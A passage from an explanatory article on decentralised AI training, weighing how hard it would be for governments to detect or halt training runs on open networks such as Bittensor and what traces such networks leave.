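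The other risk is that a dangerous model would be harder to stop. Even when anyone can download a model's weights, running it for millions of people takes specialised computers. These are mostly in large data centres, and a government can order the owners to stop. In a network of equals with no central organiser, participants could join without permission and replace any machine that dropped out, and no single person could carry out an order to shut the network down.

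Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the opposing view. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, told the publication that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments could follow their chip purchases, and cloud companies already keep records of what customers rent. By sharing these records, the cloud companies could also notice a job split among them. Secret sites would be hard to build because even the smaller ones would be large and need long fibre-optic cables between them.

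This answer is convincing for a single company with many data centres, but less complete for an open network, whose participants may each own only a few chips. Such a network leaves different traces, because it cannot recruit strangers in secret. It has to publish its software, explain how to join, and pay participants, usually on a public ledger. Government investigators could read the same instructions and take part. Pluralis, for example, logged the internet addresses of people who asked to join its run. A private network with secret membership would leave fewer traces, but would find it harder to gather enough computing power.

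People who know that a run exists may still be unable to stop it, particularly when the participants are anonymous and live in many countries. How much this matters depends on what the network can build. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society has good enough defences. Covenant-72B was far behind the frontier. Reinforcement learning is a greater concern because it suits scattered machines better, and the *Transformer* article warns that its reassurance might not last for this reason.

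There are also reasons to accept some loss of control. Kryś and colleagues point out that collectively owned models could limit the power of a few companies, and that countries could train a model together without sending their data abroad. Another reason is that a government can misuse the power to switch off any AI system.

In 2025 Kryś and colleagues found that no training system was fully decentralised, and Bittensor was still not fully decentralised in 2026. A government that wanted to interfere with training on Bittensor could start with the Opentensor Foundation, whose three keyholders can change the rules for paying miners. Participants might respond by copying the software and starting a new network, but they would have to persuade investors to value its tokens. If the Foundation gives up its keys, as it says it intends to, users will have less reason to fear a decision by three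 people, but regulators will have no obvious person or organisation to contact.
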